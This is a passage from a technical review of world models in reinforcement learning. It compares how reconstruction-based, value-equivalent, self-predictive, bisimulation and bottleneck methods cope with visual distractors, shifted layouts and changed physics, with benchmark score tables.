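In a real task, the agent has rewards to guide it. Hutson, Kauvar and Haber (2024), in *Policy-shaped prediction*, therefore built a distractor for two tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. They call it Reafferent Control, after "reafference", the biological term for sensations caused by an animal's own movements. A person's shadow is an everyday example, since it is intricate and moves with the person but is rarely useful.

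Each of the 2,500 backgrounds is a 16 by 16 grid of randomly coloured squares. The time elapsed in the episode (625 possible values) and the agent's last action (sorted into four groups) determine which one appears. A model can learn to predict every background exactly, but the backgrounds don't help the agent move.

The agents train with these backgrounds from the beginning. On Cheetah Run, where a two-legged body must run, DreamerV3 scored 521 with the ordinary background and 158 with the new ones. DrQ-v2, which is model-free, fell only from 736 to 565. On Hopper Stand, a harder balancing task, DreamerV3 fell from 867 to 5 and DrQ-v2 from 753 to 210, though DrQ-v2's results varied greatly over three runs.

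DreamerV3's reconstructions showed the coloured squares almost perfectly but blurred the cheetah or replaced it with background, especially where the outcome of a movement was uncertain. In a control experiment, Hutson and colleagues used the same backgrounds but picked one at random at each step, and DreamerV3 learned to run. The squares therefore do harm because the model can learn to predict them, not just because they hide the cheetah.

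Hutson and colleagues attribute DrQ-v2's robustness to training its encoder as part of learning to act. A world model learns from a separate objective, and can improve on it while the agent gets no better at running.

However, reconstruction can't be the only cause. DreamerPro, which is similar to DreamerV3 but learns without reconstructing the image, did even worse on Cheetah Run, where its score fell from 908 to 40.

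### Splitting the latent state

A method needs some rule for recognising distractors before it can keep them out. One family of methods divides the latent state into one part for the task and another for everything else.

*Learning Task Informed Abstractions* (2021), or TIA, treats anything that carries no information about the reward as a distractor. It trains a task model to predict the reward, alongside a distractor model trained so that the reward can't be predicted from it. The two models reconstruct the image together, so the distractor model can represent the scenery and keep it out of the task model.

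Denoised MDP adds a second test, whether the agent can affect something, and keeps only what passes both tests in the part of the state meant for control. Iso-Dream separates what the agent controls from what moves by itself. To find the controllable part, it uses inverse dynamics, a technique for inferring from the change between two moments which action the agent took.

Hutson and colleagues compared two of these methods with their own, Policy-Shaped Prediction, on Cheetah Run. The table also includes a more ordinary distractor, grey video filmed from a moving car.

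| Agent | Ordinary background | Driving video | Background set by action and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 521 | 244 | 158 |
| TIA | 774 | 549 | 200 |
| Denoised MDP | 763 | 397 | 7 |
| Policy-Shaped Prediction | 712 | 409 | 383 |
| DrQ-v2 (model-free) | 736 | 364 | 565 |

The splitting methods do well against the driving video, which fits their definition of a distractor because it is unrelated to the reward and the agent can't affect it. The coloured squares don't fit that definition. They change with the agent's actions, and they show how much time has passed, which helps predict the reward because a cheetah that starts from a standstill runs faster later on. Denoised MDP reconstructed the squares in fine detail and the cheetah only vaguely. TIA averaged 200 over three runs with a standard deviation of 204, so at least one run probably learned something and at least one learned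 almost nothing.

These methods can fail even with ordinary video backgrounds. Zhang and colleagues ran Denoised MDP and Iso-Dream++, a later version of Iso-Dream, on six control tasks with video backgrounds, and both had lower average scores than DreamerV3 with no remedy. On Finger Spin with continuous video, Iso-Dream++ scored 6 and DreamerV3 scored 218. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the two training signals conflict, because the image term still trains the encoder to keep the whole picture while the other trains it to sort what the picture contains. They used colour video and also removed the floor, which may be why Denoised MDP did so much worse than in Hutson and colleagues' test.

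### Weighting the pixels

Policy-Shaped Prediction keeps DreamerV3's single latent state and changes how much each pixel counts. It takes a distractor to be anything that has little effect on what the agent does. For each pixel $x_j$, it calculates how strongly a small change there would alter the policy's action $a$. These values are noisy, so a pretrained segmentation model divides the image into objects and the method averages the values within each one:

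$$W_i = \frac{1}{|S(i)|} \sum_{j \in S(i)} \left|\frac{\partial a}{\partial x_j}\right|,$$

where $S(i)$ is the set of pixels in the same object as pixel $i$. It then rescales the weights so that they average 1, and mixes them with a uniform weight in the proportion 0.9 to 0.1.

In the earlier example, suppose the policy responds only to the bed's 36 pixels. Each bed pixel then gets a weight of about 102, and each background pixel gets 0.1. The bed's total weight is now about nine times the background's, instead of a hundredth of it. The uniform part of the weighting matters early in training, when the policy is still bad. If the model reconstructed only what a bad policy responds to, it might never learn what a better policy would need.

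A third component targets the distractor's link to the agent's own actions. A small network learns to predict the previous action from the encoded image, while training pushes the encoder to make that prediction impossible. The agent already has access to its previous action, so removing this information from the encoding takes away nothing it needs.

On Cheetah Run with the coloured squares, this last component seems to account for much of the improvement. Adding it to DreamerV3 without pixel weights raised the score from 158 to 324, while the full method reached 383. Using pixel weights and segmentation without this component gave a score of 231. Because the previous action helps choose the background in this test, a method that removes traces of that action has a built-in advantage.

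The approach was unreliable on Hopper Stand. With the coloured squares, only one of three runs learned to stand. With the driving video, a small, fast segmentation model had trouble separating the grey platform from the grey video, and the score fell from 418 to 187. A larger version of the same model raised it to 465. The method also assumes that every pixel belongs to one object, which would be hard to apply to shadows or reflections. Hutson and colleagues' version trains at about a quarter of DreamerV3's speed.

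### Redrawing only part of the image

The size of the background would matter less if the latent state didn't have to account for the whole picture. *Make the Pertinent Salient* (2024) filters out as much irrelevant content as possible from the picture that the model has to reconstruct. This requires knowing which parts are relevant, which StarWM and TaskSense try to learn from the agent's own experience.

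StarWM, Zhang and colleagues' method, lays an 8 by 8 grid over the image and learns four attention maps that select cells. Only the selected content enters the latent state. A separate network redraws the rest directly from the current image, and the agent discards that network's output during imagined rollouts. Two signals train the attention. One is inverse dynamics, which favours regions that change in response to the agent's actions. The other is a requirement that consecutive frames look more alike than frames from different episodes, which favours anything that lasts through an episode. StarWM blocks errors in the redrawn image from changing the attention.

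That block is essential. When Zhang and colleagues removed it and also let the dynamics model's errors shape the attention, the score on Walker Walk with random video frames fell from 873 to 181. The attention spread almost evenly over the picture, as one would expect from reconstruction bias.

On NoisyShape, StarWM still identifies the shape 99.6% of the time after 15 imagined steps, and its latent state holds little more about position than guessing would give. These are the average scores on the six control tasks:

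| Agent | Ordinary background | Continuous video | Random video frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 826 | 165 | 247 |
| Denoised MDP | not reported | 96 | 109 |
| Iso-Dream++ | not reported | 55 | 105 |
| StarWM | 794 | 437 | 472 |
| StarWM with reward prediction | not reported | 538 | 542 |

DreamerV3 did worse with continuous video than with random frames, even though it trained for three times as many steps on the continuous video. This fits Hutson and colleagues' control experiment, in which predictable scenery also did more harm than unpredictable scenery.

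StarWM's rule fails when an object matters to the task but moves without the agent directly controlling it. In Ball-in-Cup, the ball swings from a string and the agent controls only the cup. StarWM scored 948 on the ordinary background, but 98 with random frames and 114 with continuous video. Also training the attention to predict reward raised both of the lower scores to about 300.

StarWM's failure on Reacher is more surprising. A jointed arm has to touch a target that stays put, and with continuous video DreamerV3 scored 881 while StarWM scored 391. Inverse dynamics doesn't train StarWM to represent the target, because the target never responds to the agent's actions. The other signal doesn't single out the target either, because the video identifies the episode just as well. DreamerV3 did better because it stores nearly everything, including the target. Adding reward prediction raised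 StarWM's score to 789, still below DreamerV3's.

*TaskSense* (Islam and Huber, 2026) applies the mask earlier. The agent uses its previous latent state to predict where to look next, and dims the rest of the image before encoding it. It then reconstructs only the dimmed image. A penalty keeps the visible area small, and inverse dynamics prevents the mask from hiding everything. On Cheetah Run, the mask leaves the legs visible and hides the torso and the background.

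TaskSense averaged 490 over six tasks and DreamerV3 averaged 397 when a random video frame appeared behind the agent at every step. Islam and Huber regard random frames as substantially more challenging than continuous video. However, results from Zhang and colleagues and from Hutson and colleagues suggest that continuous video is harder for a model that redraws the image, and TaskSense has not yet been tested on it.

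TaskSense also did worse than DreamerV3 on ordinary backgrounds without distractors, averaging 708 to DreamerV3's 777. On Walker Run, it scored 474 to DreamerV3's 724. With distractors, TaskSense failed to solve two of the tasks, scoring 140 on Cartpole Swingup, down from 865, and 2 on Hopper Hop, down from 221. DreamerV3 did no better on either. Islam and Huber acknowledge that their method assumes the information that reveals the agent's action is the information that matters for the task. None of their six tasks has a stationary goal, which would test that assumption as it did for StarWM.

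### When the change first appears at test time

All these agents trained with the distractors present, so their scores are not evidence that they would cope with a newly painted wall. Hutson and colleagues came closest to testing this when they changed the rule for choosing backgrounds after a million steps. Policy-Shaped Prediction recovered quickly in both runs, but it kept training after the change.

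The agent may not cope with a new background without further training, because the pixel weights affect only how the world model learns. In use, it is an ordinary DreamerV3 agent whose encoder receives the whole image. If the background never changes during training, nothing teaches the policy to ignore it. On the ordinary background, weighting pixels without segmentation or the action component lowered DreamerV3's score on Cheetah Run from 521 to 418. Hutson and colleagues suspect that the policy, having never seen the background change, was so sensitive to changes in it that the method gave the background high importance.

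TaskSense has a better chance in principle, because if its mask already hides the wall, a new wall colour barely reaches the encoder. Islam and Huber trained separate agents for ordinary and distracting backgrounds and didn't report testing either agent in the other's setting, so we don't know whether this works. Masking couldn't help much with a recoloured cheetah or a change of lighting. It also wouldn't solve the problem of the repainted house, where the robot needs the walls to find its way.

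In *World Models with Configurable Perception*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested world models on distractors that weren't in the training data. They added moving lookalikes to three tasks, including extra T-shaped blocks in Push-T. LeWM, which doesn't reconstruct images, succeeded 81% of the time with no lookalikes, 22% with one and 3% with eight. Training it with the same number of lookalikes as in the test didn't help, and with one lookalike it succeeded only 4% of the time. More data doesn't identify which of several similar moving blocks the model is supposed to push.

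ConfigWM's instructions name the objects that matter to the task, such as "gray T block", and anything they leave out is a distractor. Its success rate on Push-T fell only from 49% to 37% when eight lookalike distractors were added, although its dynamics model had trained without any. Its encoder, however, had already trained on pairs of cluttered and clean pictures from the same environments, so the lookalikes weren't new to every part of the agent.

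The clearest zero-shot evidence on changes of appearance comes from agents trained to handle them. *Dream to Generalize* (2025) uses the right kind of test for its method, training agents on simple backgrounds and testing them on complex ones. Park and colleagues report that VIGOR, their method for keeping latent states consistent, raised DreamerV3's average score under unfamiliar visual changes from 635 to 768 on the control tasks and from 64 to 98 on the robot-arm tasks. Without VIGOR, DreamerV3's performance on the control tasks dropped sharply under strong changes to the camera position, background colour, background video and light colour.

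## World models trained without reconstructing the image

A world model that doesn't have to reconstruct the image is less likely to store details irrelevant to the task, such as wallpaper. Several methods therefore drop the image reconstruction loss and train the latent state on other signals, such as rewards and values or the model's own next latent state.

### Value equivalence

MuZero's model has to predict only rewards, values and the results of its own search. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave this approach a theory. A planner uses its model to update estimates of value. For a policy $\pi$ and a function $v$ that assigns a number to every state, one update is

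$$\mathcal{T}_\pi[v](s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi,\; s' \sim p}\big[r(s,a) + \gamma v(s')\big],$$

the next reward plus the discounted value of wherever the agent ends up. A learned model has its own version, $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi$, which uses predicted rewards and next states. The model is value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal{V}$, if

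$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v = \tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v \quad \text{for all } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and } v \in \mathcal{V}.$$

Next states are interchangeable under this definition if they have the same value under every function in $\mathcal{V}$. For example, if a green hallway and a white one both have a value of 0.8 under every function, the model can predict either.

If the two sets contain every policy and every function, only the true model passes, but with smaller sets many other models also pass. In an environment with 100 states and four actions, the transition probabilities contain 100 × 4 × 99 = 39,600 free numbers. Ten value functions, checked for every action in every state, give 4,000 equations, too few to determine all 39,600.

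Grimm and colleagues regard this freedom as an advantage, because a small network can learn whichever of these models is simplest. In their experiments with models of limited capacity, value-equivalent models led to better policies than models trained to predict the next state, especially when capacity was lowest. But each agent acted in the environment its data came from, where it didn't matter which of the equivalent models it had learned.

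MuZero starts from a remembered situation at time $t$, runs its model for $K$ steps along the actions it really took, and minimises

$$c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2 + \sum_{k=0}^{K} \Big[ L_{\text{reward}}(\hat u_k, u_{t+k}) + L_{\text{value}}(\hat v_k, z_{t+k}) + L_{\text{policy}}(\hat \pi_k, \pi_{t+k}) \Big].$$

A hat marks a prediction made $k$ steps into the rollout. The reward term compares the predicted reward with the real reward $u$. The value term compares the predicted value with a target $z$, which for Atari is the sum of the next few real rewards and the search's estimate of the rest. The policy term compares the predicted policy with the move probabilities $\pi$ from the search, and the term in front of the sum keeps the network's weights $\theta$ small. Schrittwieser and colleagues used $K = 5$. According to *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), a model that brings a simplified version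 of this loss to zero predicts the correct value for every policy the loss covers. In practice, the loss covers only actions MuZero took in states it visited.

### A blue wall that predicts the reward

Suppose the robot reaches the end of a hallway and has to turn left or right. The bedroom doorway is on the left in some episodes and on the right in others. Turning towards it earns 1 point and turning away earns nothing. In training, the wall on the doorway's side is always blue and the other wall is always white. A television between them shows random pictures.

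One encoder records only which side the doorway is on, and another records only which side the blue wall is on. Both ignore the television. Either encoder allows perfect predictions of the reward, the value and the best turn, so MuZero's three prediction terms are the same for both encoders.

Then someone swaps the wall colours. The agent with the doorway encoder still turns the right way every time, while the agent with the wall encoder always turns the wrong way. If the colours were random instead, the agent with the wall encoder would be right half the time.

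An encoder that detects the blue wall instead of the doorway would pass a test with new television programmes, so robustness to distractors doesn't show that an agent has learned the right cue. The agent may well learn to rely on the wall, because a large patch of blue is probably easier for a network to detect than the outline of a doorway.

A model that reconstructs the image would have to keep the doorway, the wall colour and the television picture, if it had the capacity. Its policy could still follow the blue wall. But the latent state would include the doorway's position, which the wall encoder discards, so a new policy could learn to use that position without a new encoder.

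### How accurate MuZero's model is

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, measured how close MuZero comes to value equivalence. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, 30 on Lunar Lander and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. For a given state and sequence of $h$ actions, they compared the real discounted rewards with the model's predictions:

$$\left|\, \sum_{k=0}^{h-1} \gamma^k u_{t+k} - \sum_{k=0}^{h-1} \gamma^k \hat u_k \,\right|.$$

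For the policy that gathered the data, the errors were close to zero over short horizons but grew over longer ones. The models were therefore not fully value equivalent even for the behaviour they were trained on.

The researchers then ranked all possible sequences of four actions (eight in Cart Pole) by how likely the agent was to take them. The model's error was larger for less likely sequences. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training also incorrectly estimated the value of policies that the same agents learned later. This limits planning because a planner can't identify a better policy if the model estimates that policy's value incorrectly.

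MuZero can play well despite this because of how it searches. At each point in its tree of possible futures, it tries the action with the highest

$$Q(z,a) + c\,\pi(a \mid z)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(z,b)}}{1 + N(z,a)},$$

where $Q$ is the action's estimated value, $N$ counts how often the search has tried it, and $\pi$ is its probability under the learned policy, known as the policy prior. A low prior gives the action a small bonus, so the search rarely tries it. The search mostly stays with familiar actions, where the model is most accurate.

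To test the model without this guidance, He and colleagues gave every action the same prior and replaced the value network's estimates with random rollouts in the model. Planning then failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. It worked to some extent in Cart Pole, though much worse than the same search with a perfect model. When they restored the learned prior, planning did somewhat better than the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but no better in Breakout. They also measured the model's errors in Cart Pole and confirmed that the prior kept the search on action sequences where those errors were smaller.

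Results in Go are more favourable to the learned model. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero played as well when searching with its learned model as with a perfect one, even when it searched for about 100 times as long per move as in training. But the search also used the policy prior, which steers it towards likely moves, so the result doesn't show how accurate the model is for unlikely ones.

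None of these environments changed after training. In a rearranged house, the best route may be one the old policy rarely took. The model would probably be least accurate along that route, and the prior would steer the search away from it.

### Predicting the next latent state

TD-MPC2 and joint-embedding models such as LeWM also train the model to predict its own next latent state. With an encoder $f$ and a dynamics model $T$, the loss is

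$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert T(f(o_t), a_t) - f(o_{t+1}) \big\rVert^2.$$

This latent self-prediction has a trivial solution, because the encoder produces both the input and the target. If the encoder gives every image the same vector, the prediction error is zero. Researchers call this collapse, and it is roughly what happened in Min and colleagues' extreme case with LeWM.

There are several ways to prevent this collapse. TD-MPC2 also has to predict rewards and values, which it can't do from a constant vector if they vary. DINO-WM uses a frozen encoder, which can't collapse during training. *LeWorldModel* (2026) introduced LeWM, which learns its encoder from pixels and so needs an extra loss term to keep its latent states spread out. VICReg, a widely used term of this kind, penalises any coordinate of the latent state that varies by less than a set amount across a batch of images. It also penalises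 correlations between coordinates, so that they don't all store the same information.

But latent states can be spread out and still leave out what the agent needs. Suppose an agent trains in many houses, each with wallpaper of a different colour, and its encoder outputs only that colour. The colour stays the same throughout an episode, so the next latent state is perfectly predictable. It differs between houses, so the latent states are spread out. Yet they contain nothing about where the agent is. *JEPA-Bisim* (Toso, Shadunts and colleagues, 2026) describes this tendency to encode "slow features" as a basic limitation of joint-embedding models.

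### Grouping situations by what follows

Bisimulation ignores how situations look and compares what can happen in them. Two situations are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and leads to situations that are again bisimilar. To allow for degrees of similarity, researchers turned this into a distance:

$$d(s_i, s_j) = \max_a \Big[(1-c)\,\big|R(s_i,a) - R(s_j,a)\big| + c\,W_1\big(P(\cdot \mid s_i,a),\, P(\cdot \mid s_j,a);\, d\big)\Big].$$

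Here $0 \le c < 1$, and $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution of next states into the other. The distance between two next states is $d$ itself.

This formula doesn't use pixels, so it should be invariant to appearance. For example, the robot could be at the same spot in a white house or in an otherwise identical green one. Every action earns the same reward in both houses and leads to another pair of matching spots. If $D$ is the largest distance between any such pair, then $D \le cD$, and since $c$ is below 1, $D$ must be zero. An encoder whose distances equal $d$ therefore gives both spots the same latent state.

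In *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (2020), Zhang, McAllister and colleagues built a practical version called Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC). It trains the encoder on pairs of remembered situations so that the distance between their latent states matches the difference in their rewards plus the discounted distance between their predicted next states. DBC uses its dynamics model only to train the encoder, so the agent itself is model-free.

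The exact distance is computed over every action, which is impractical with images, so DBC uses only the actions the agent's own policy takes. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) explains that this weakens the promise that the distance will ignore irrelevant details. Suppose the robot happens to turn left whenever the television shows a cat. The picture now affects where the robot goes, so two situations that differ only in the picture end up far apart. Similarly, once the policy follows the blue wall, the wall's colour affects what happens next and becomes relevant to the distance.

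Even the exact distance wouldn't help if the agent could estimate it only from the training episodes. To learn that the doorway matters and the wall colour doesn't, it would have to compare situations with the same doorway but different wall colours, and the training episodes include no such situations.

*Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) reports that learned bisimulation can also retain time-correlated noise and miss features the agent needs for control if the reward carries too little information about them.

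### Bisimulation under changed backgrounds

Zhang, McAllister and colleagues trained DBC on control tasks with coloured circles drifting in the background, then tested it without further training on backgrounds of natural video. They report that it had learned to ignore the background. They also trained it in a driving simulator with changing clouds and sunlight. After 100,000 training steps, it drove 179 metres on average, compared with 123 for SAC and 107 for DeepMDP, an agent that learns by predicting rewards and its next latent state. In both experiments the scenery varied during training, which gave the agent evidence that the scenery was irrelevant.

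A much larger comparison casts doubt on how much bisimulation contributed. Luo and colleagues tested seven methods on 20 control tasks with numerical observations and 14 with images, adding various kinds of noise. DBC was consistently the worst, while SAC and DeepMDP, which don't use a bisimulation distance, did well. Greyscale video backgrounds, the usual test in earlier studies, were not much harder for either method than plain ones.

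Some of the earlier gains probably came from other parts of the agents. Luo and colleagues added layer normalisation, which rescales the latent state to a standard range, to DeepMDP. Its average score on six of the tasks with numerical observations rose from 364 to 790, about the same as the 776 of SimSR, the best distance-based method on such tasks. An encoder trained only to match distances also filtered out less noise than one trained only on latent self-prediction. These comparisons used the same kind of noise in training and testing, so they measure how well agents learn when distractors are present.

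Toso and colleagues tested a world model on backgrounds it had not trained on. They added a small bisimulation encoder on top of DINO-WM's frozen one and left out the reward part of the distance. The task was PointMaze, in which the agent moves a point through a maze. There were four new backgrounds and one test with moving coloured dots. These are the success rates, calculated from the losses they report:

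| Model | Original background | Average over the five changes | Worst change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | 80% | 63% | 48% |
| DINO-WM, trained partly on altered backgrounds | 82% | 76% | 64% |
| Bisimulation on DINOv2 | 78% | 80% | 76% |
| Bisimulation, encoder trained from scratch | 68% | 48% | 26% |

Each figure for a single background comes from only 50 attempts, so differences of a few points mean little. But the model with bisimulation and no pretrained encoder did worse than plain DINO-WM, so bisimulation by itself did not make the agent robust.

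Toso and colleagues' method of preventing collapse may also have helped. In DINOv2's output for PointMaze, the direction with the most variation mainly reflects the background and layout. Ordinary VICReg could force the new encoder to preserve that variation, so they adapted it to apply mainly to the other directions. This change assumes that the direction with the most variation contains most of the irrelevant detail.

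On Push-T, with only 1,000 training samples, the method succeeded 33% of the time on average across the changes, compared with 25% for DINO-WM. On the original background, it succeeded less often than DINO-WM, 36% of the time compared with 48%.

### Limiting what each image can add

An information bottleneck limits how much of the image can enter the latent state. Zhu, Gadipudi and colleagues (2023), in *RePo*, took an agent like Dreamer, removed the image term and trained the model to solve

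$$\max\; \mathbb{E}\sum_t \ln q(r_t \mid z_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big[p(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t, x_{t+1})\,\|\,q(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t)\big] \le \epsilon.$$

Here $x_{t+1}$ is the encoded new image. The first part favours accurate reward predictions. The second limits the same kind of divergence that DreamerV3 penalises. Encoding random television pictures would add to this divergence without helping to predict rewards, so the model does best to leave them out.

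Zhu and colleagues tested RePo and Dreamer on a real TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, in a furnished room with two televisions playing random videos. After 15,000 steps, RePo reached the goal in 62.5% of trials and Dreamer reached it in none.

A bottleneck is much less effective at removing wall colour. The colour is new information only at the start of an episode, and after that the model needs almost no further information to predict it. In the blue-wall example, the doorway's side and the blue wall's side each take one bit to store. Because each reveals the other, storing both still takes only one bit, so the bottleneck does not favour storing the doorway's side over the wall's.

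Zhu and colleagues found that RePo's encoder was not invariant to unfamiliar backgrounds. When they moved agents from static backgrounds to video, they had to retrain the encoder, using ten pairs of matching recordings from the old and new settings. They left the dynamics model and policy unchanged, and the agents regained nearly all their performance within 50,000 steps.

*Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (Freed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) combines a bottleneck with bisimulation in a method called VIBES. The dynamics model predicts the next latent state from only the current latent state and action, while a second network predicts it from the agent's full history. If the second network predicts better, the latent state may have lost information needed for the prediction, and training penalises the difference.

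Freed and colleagues prove that a perfect solution would be a bisimulation if one is attainable and the training data cover all histories and actions. The blue-wall data do not cover them all. They also point out that an encoder could satisfy the objective by keeping the entire history. Freed and colleagues limit the latent state's capacity by adding a fixed amount of noise to it, and this limit is what pressures the encoder to discard distractors.

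The VIBES paper reports that its method had the highest average score of those compared on the Distracting Control Suite and also generalised to unseen distractors. On robot-arm tasks set in realistic rooms, VIBES performed about as well as DreamerV3 while using less than a third as many parameters. Zhu and colleagues found that an earlier Dreamer performed poorly on the same robot-arm benchmark and blamed reconstruction. But DreamerV3 also reconstructs the image and did about as well as VIBES, so reconstruction probably does not fully explain the earlier agent's poor performance.

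### Keeping too much or keeping the wrong things

The training signals differ in what they make the latent state keep:

| Training signal | What the latent state has to keep | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Image reconstruction | Whatever affects many pixels | Small objects, even important ones |
| Rewards, values and policy | Any cue that predicts them in training | Everything else, including better cues |
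| Latent self-prediction, with a term against collapse | Features that vary across the data and are easy to predict | Details that are hard to predict |
| Bisimulation | Differences in reward and in what follows | Details that affected neither in training |
| Reward prediction with a bottleneck | A compact set of cues for the reward | Details that cost information and don't help predict reward |

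World models trained to reconstruct the image tend to keep too much detail, while those trained with other signals may keep the wrong information. Some agents combine training signals. On Procgen, for example, adding self-prediction to MuZero improved its scores on new levels. But those agents had trained on hundreds of different levels, which gave them evidence about what stays the same when the details change.

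If every training hallway is white, none of these signals requires the agent to ignore paint colour. Each loss is an average over the training data, so two encoders that encode white hallways identically have the same prediction loss, even if one fails completely on green ones. LeWM never reconstructs an image, but it still failed on Push-T's recoloured canvas.

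## Predicting motion in new places, layouts and physics

Even if the encoder ignored surface appearance perfectly, the dynamics model's predictions could still be specific to the place, layout or physical constants it was trained with.

### The same corridor, ten cells along

Take a corridor with cells numbered 0 to 5 and a wall at the right-hand end. Each move to the right takes the robot one cell further until it reaches cell 5, where moving right does nothing. A dynamics model that receives the cell number $x$ can fit all of this with

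$$x' = \begin{cases} x + 1 & \text{if } x \neq 5 \\ 5 & \text{if } x = 5. \end{cases}$$

In an identical corridor with cells numbered 10 to 15, the model predicts that a robot in cell 15 will move right to cell 16, which is inside the wall. A neural network might make errors even before the wall, at cell 12 for example, because it has never received a number above 5 and nothing in its training determines its output for 12.

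Suppose the model instead receives $d$, the number of free cells between the robot and the wall. Moving right then follows

$$d' = \max(d - 1,\, 0),$$

and the formula is correct at every step in both corridors. If $T_k$ is the transition function of a corridor shifted by $k$ cells, then $T_k(x, a) = T_0(x - k, a) + k$. The rule is the same and only the coordinates differ. The distance to the wall doesn't depend on $k$, so a model that uses it never has to deal with the shift.

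Training the model to predict the change in position, $x' - x$, solves only part of the problem. On open floor the change is +1 wherever the corridor is, but the exception for the wall still refers to cell 5. Using distances has a drawback too, because if the bed is in only one of the two corridors, a robot that knows only its distance from the wall can't tell whether it is in the corridor with the bed.

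### One room out of four

Mesbah and Wu compared these kinds of input in their four-room grid. They trained Dyna-Q, which learns action values partly from transitions that its model generates, and TD-MPC, the predecessor of TD-MPC2. Each agent trained for 100,000 steps in one room, 13 cells across, where it could turn left, turn right or move forward one cell. They did six runs for each kind of input.

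The position input gave the agent's global coordinates and heading. The distance input gave its heading and the distance to the nearest obstacle in front, behind, left and right. The combined input included all of this information. The researchers scaled the coordinates so that 156 cells spanned the range from −1 to 1. The training room therefore covered a twelfth of the range, and the network had to extrapolate over the rest.

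They then froze the models and tested every action from every free cell and heading. If $E_c$ is the error of a one-step prediction in context $c$ and $\bar E_{\text{train}}$ the average error in the training room, they report

$$G_c = \log_{10}\!\left(\frac{E_c}{\bar E_{\text{train}}}\right).$$

A value of 0 means the error equals the training average, 1 means it is ten times as large, and 2 means it is a hundred times as large.

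With position inputs, both agents predicted worse in the other rooms, especially where the coordinates were further outside the training range. With distance inputs, the errors stayed much steadier. With combined inputs, the errors fell in between, so the networks did worse when they also had coordinates, even though they received the same distances.

To separate location from layout, the researchers also ran translation-only tests, moving the training room and its obstacles by 26 or 39 cells. As in the corridor, nothing about the motion changed, but errors with position inputs grew with the size of the shift, while errors with distance inputs stayed much more stable. Errors in the layout-only test are harder to interpret because coordinates contain no information about the new obstacles.

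The distance input is deliberately favourable. It gives the network quantities that a shift can't alter, which a robot with a camera would have to extract from its images. Mesbah and Wu call this input an "optimistic reference" and consider the combined input closer to real observations, which mix stable and changeable information.

TD-MPC's encoder could have learned to discard the coordinates. To test this, the researchers trained linear probes in the training room to predict the agent's heading and its position within the room from the latent state, then used them unchanged elsewhere. The probes didn't always transfer, and they failed worst when the room had moved and the agent received only absolute coordinates. Latent states for the same heading and position in different rooms could also become less similar after a change. This is unsurprising, since the agent had trained in only one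 room.

The study measured single-step predictions, not whether the agents reached their goal, and a hundredfold increase in a tiny error may not change any plan. None of the three inputs contains the goal's position, so even perfect predictions of motion wouldn't show an agent where to go in a new room.

### Giving the model the physical constants

When the physics changes, better coordinates can't make the old predictions correct. The most direct way to account for the new physics is to give the model a context vector, a short list of numbers such as the strength of gravity or the length of a pole.

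Prasanna, Farid and colleagues (2024), in *Dreaming of Many Worlds*, built such a vector into DreamerV3. They added the context $c$ to the update of the agent's memory:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, c).$$

The image decoder, reward predictor, actor and critic also receive $c$. Attaching $c$ to each observation is simpler, but an imagined rollout has no observations, so the latent state would have to preserve $c$ from the start. The contextual version supplies $c$ again at every step.

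The researchers used two tasks from CARL, the benchmark with adjustable physical constants: balancing a pole on a cart, and making a two-legged body walk. They trained agents on 100 values from a limited range and tested them inside and outside it. A score of 0 matches random behaviour, and 1 matches the best agent trained specifically in a similar test context, which largely corrects for some contexts being harder than others. These are the scores for agents that worked from images:

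| Agent | Pole length, inside range | Pole length, outside | Walker's strength, inside range | Walker's strength, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on one value | 0.68 | 0.06 | 0.96 | 0.46 |
| Trained on many values, without $c$ | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| $c$ attached to the observation | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.98 | 0.64 |
| $c$ at every step of the model | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.99 | 0.62 |

The agents seem to have scored low on unfamiliar pole lengths because a longer pole looks different in images, rather than because they couldn't predict unfamiliar physics. When they received numerical measurements instead, every version scored at least 0.987 outside the range, and the agent trained on a single length scored 0.995. A single image doesn't show gravity, and when gravity changed, even the image-based agent trained on one gravity value scored 0.94 on the pole task.

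The decoder's drawings support the same conclusion. When the pole was longer than any in training, the agent with $c$ attached to its observations drew the longest pole it had trained on. The agent with $c$ at every step drew a longer pole than that, though not perfectly.

Physics matters more for the walker. When the agents received numerical measurements and gravity was outside the training range, the agent trained on one value scored 0.56, the agent trained on many values without $c$ scored 0.76, and the fully contextual agent scored 0.81. But when gravity and strength both varied outside the range, the agent without $c$ scored 0.76 and the contextual agent scored 0.68. Giving the network the correct number isn't enough if it hasn't learned how such a large or small value affects motion.

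### Working out the physics from recent motion

A robot rarely has direct measurements of the floor's friction or its own mass, but it can often infer them. Suppose it pushes itself forward with a force of 10 newtons for 0.1 seconds. Since $\Delta v = F\,\Delta t / m$, a speed gain of 0.1 metres per second means its mass is 10 kilograms, and a gain of 0.05 metres per second means its mass is 20 kilograms.

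Lee, Seo and colleagues (2020), in *Context-aware Dynamics Model for Generalization in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a separate network, the context encoder $g$, to make this kind of inference from the last $K$ steps:

$$\hat c_t = g\big((\Delta s_{t-K}, a_{t-K}), \dots, (\Delta s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\big).$$

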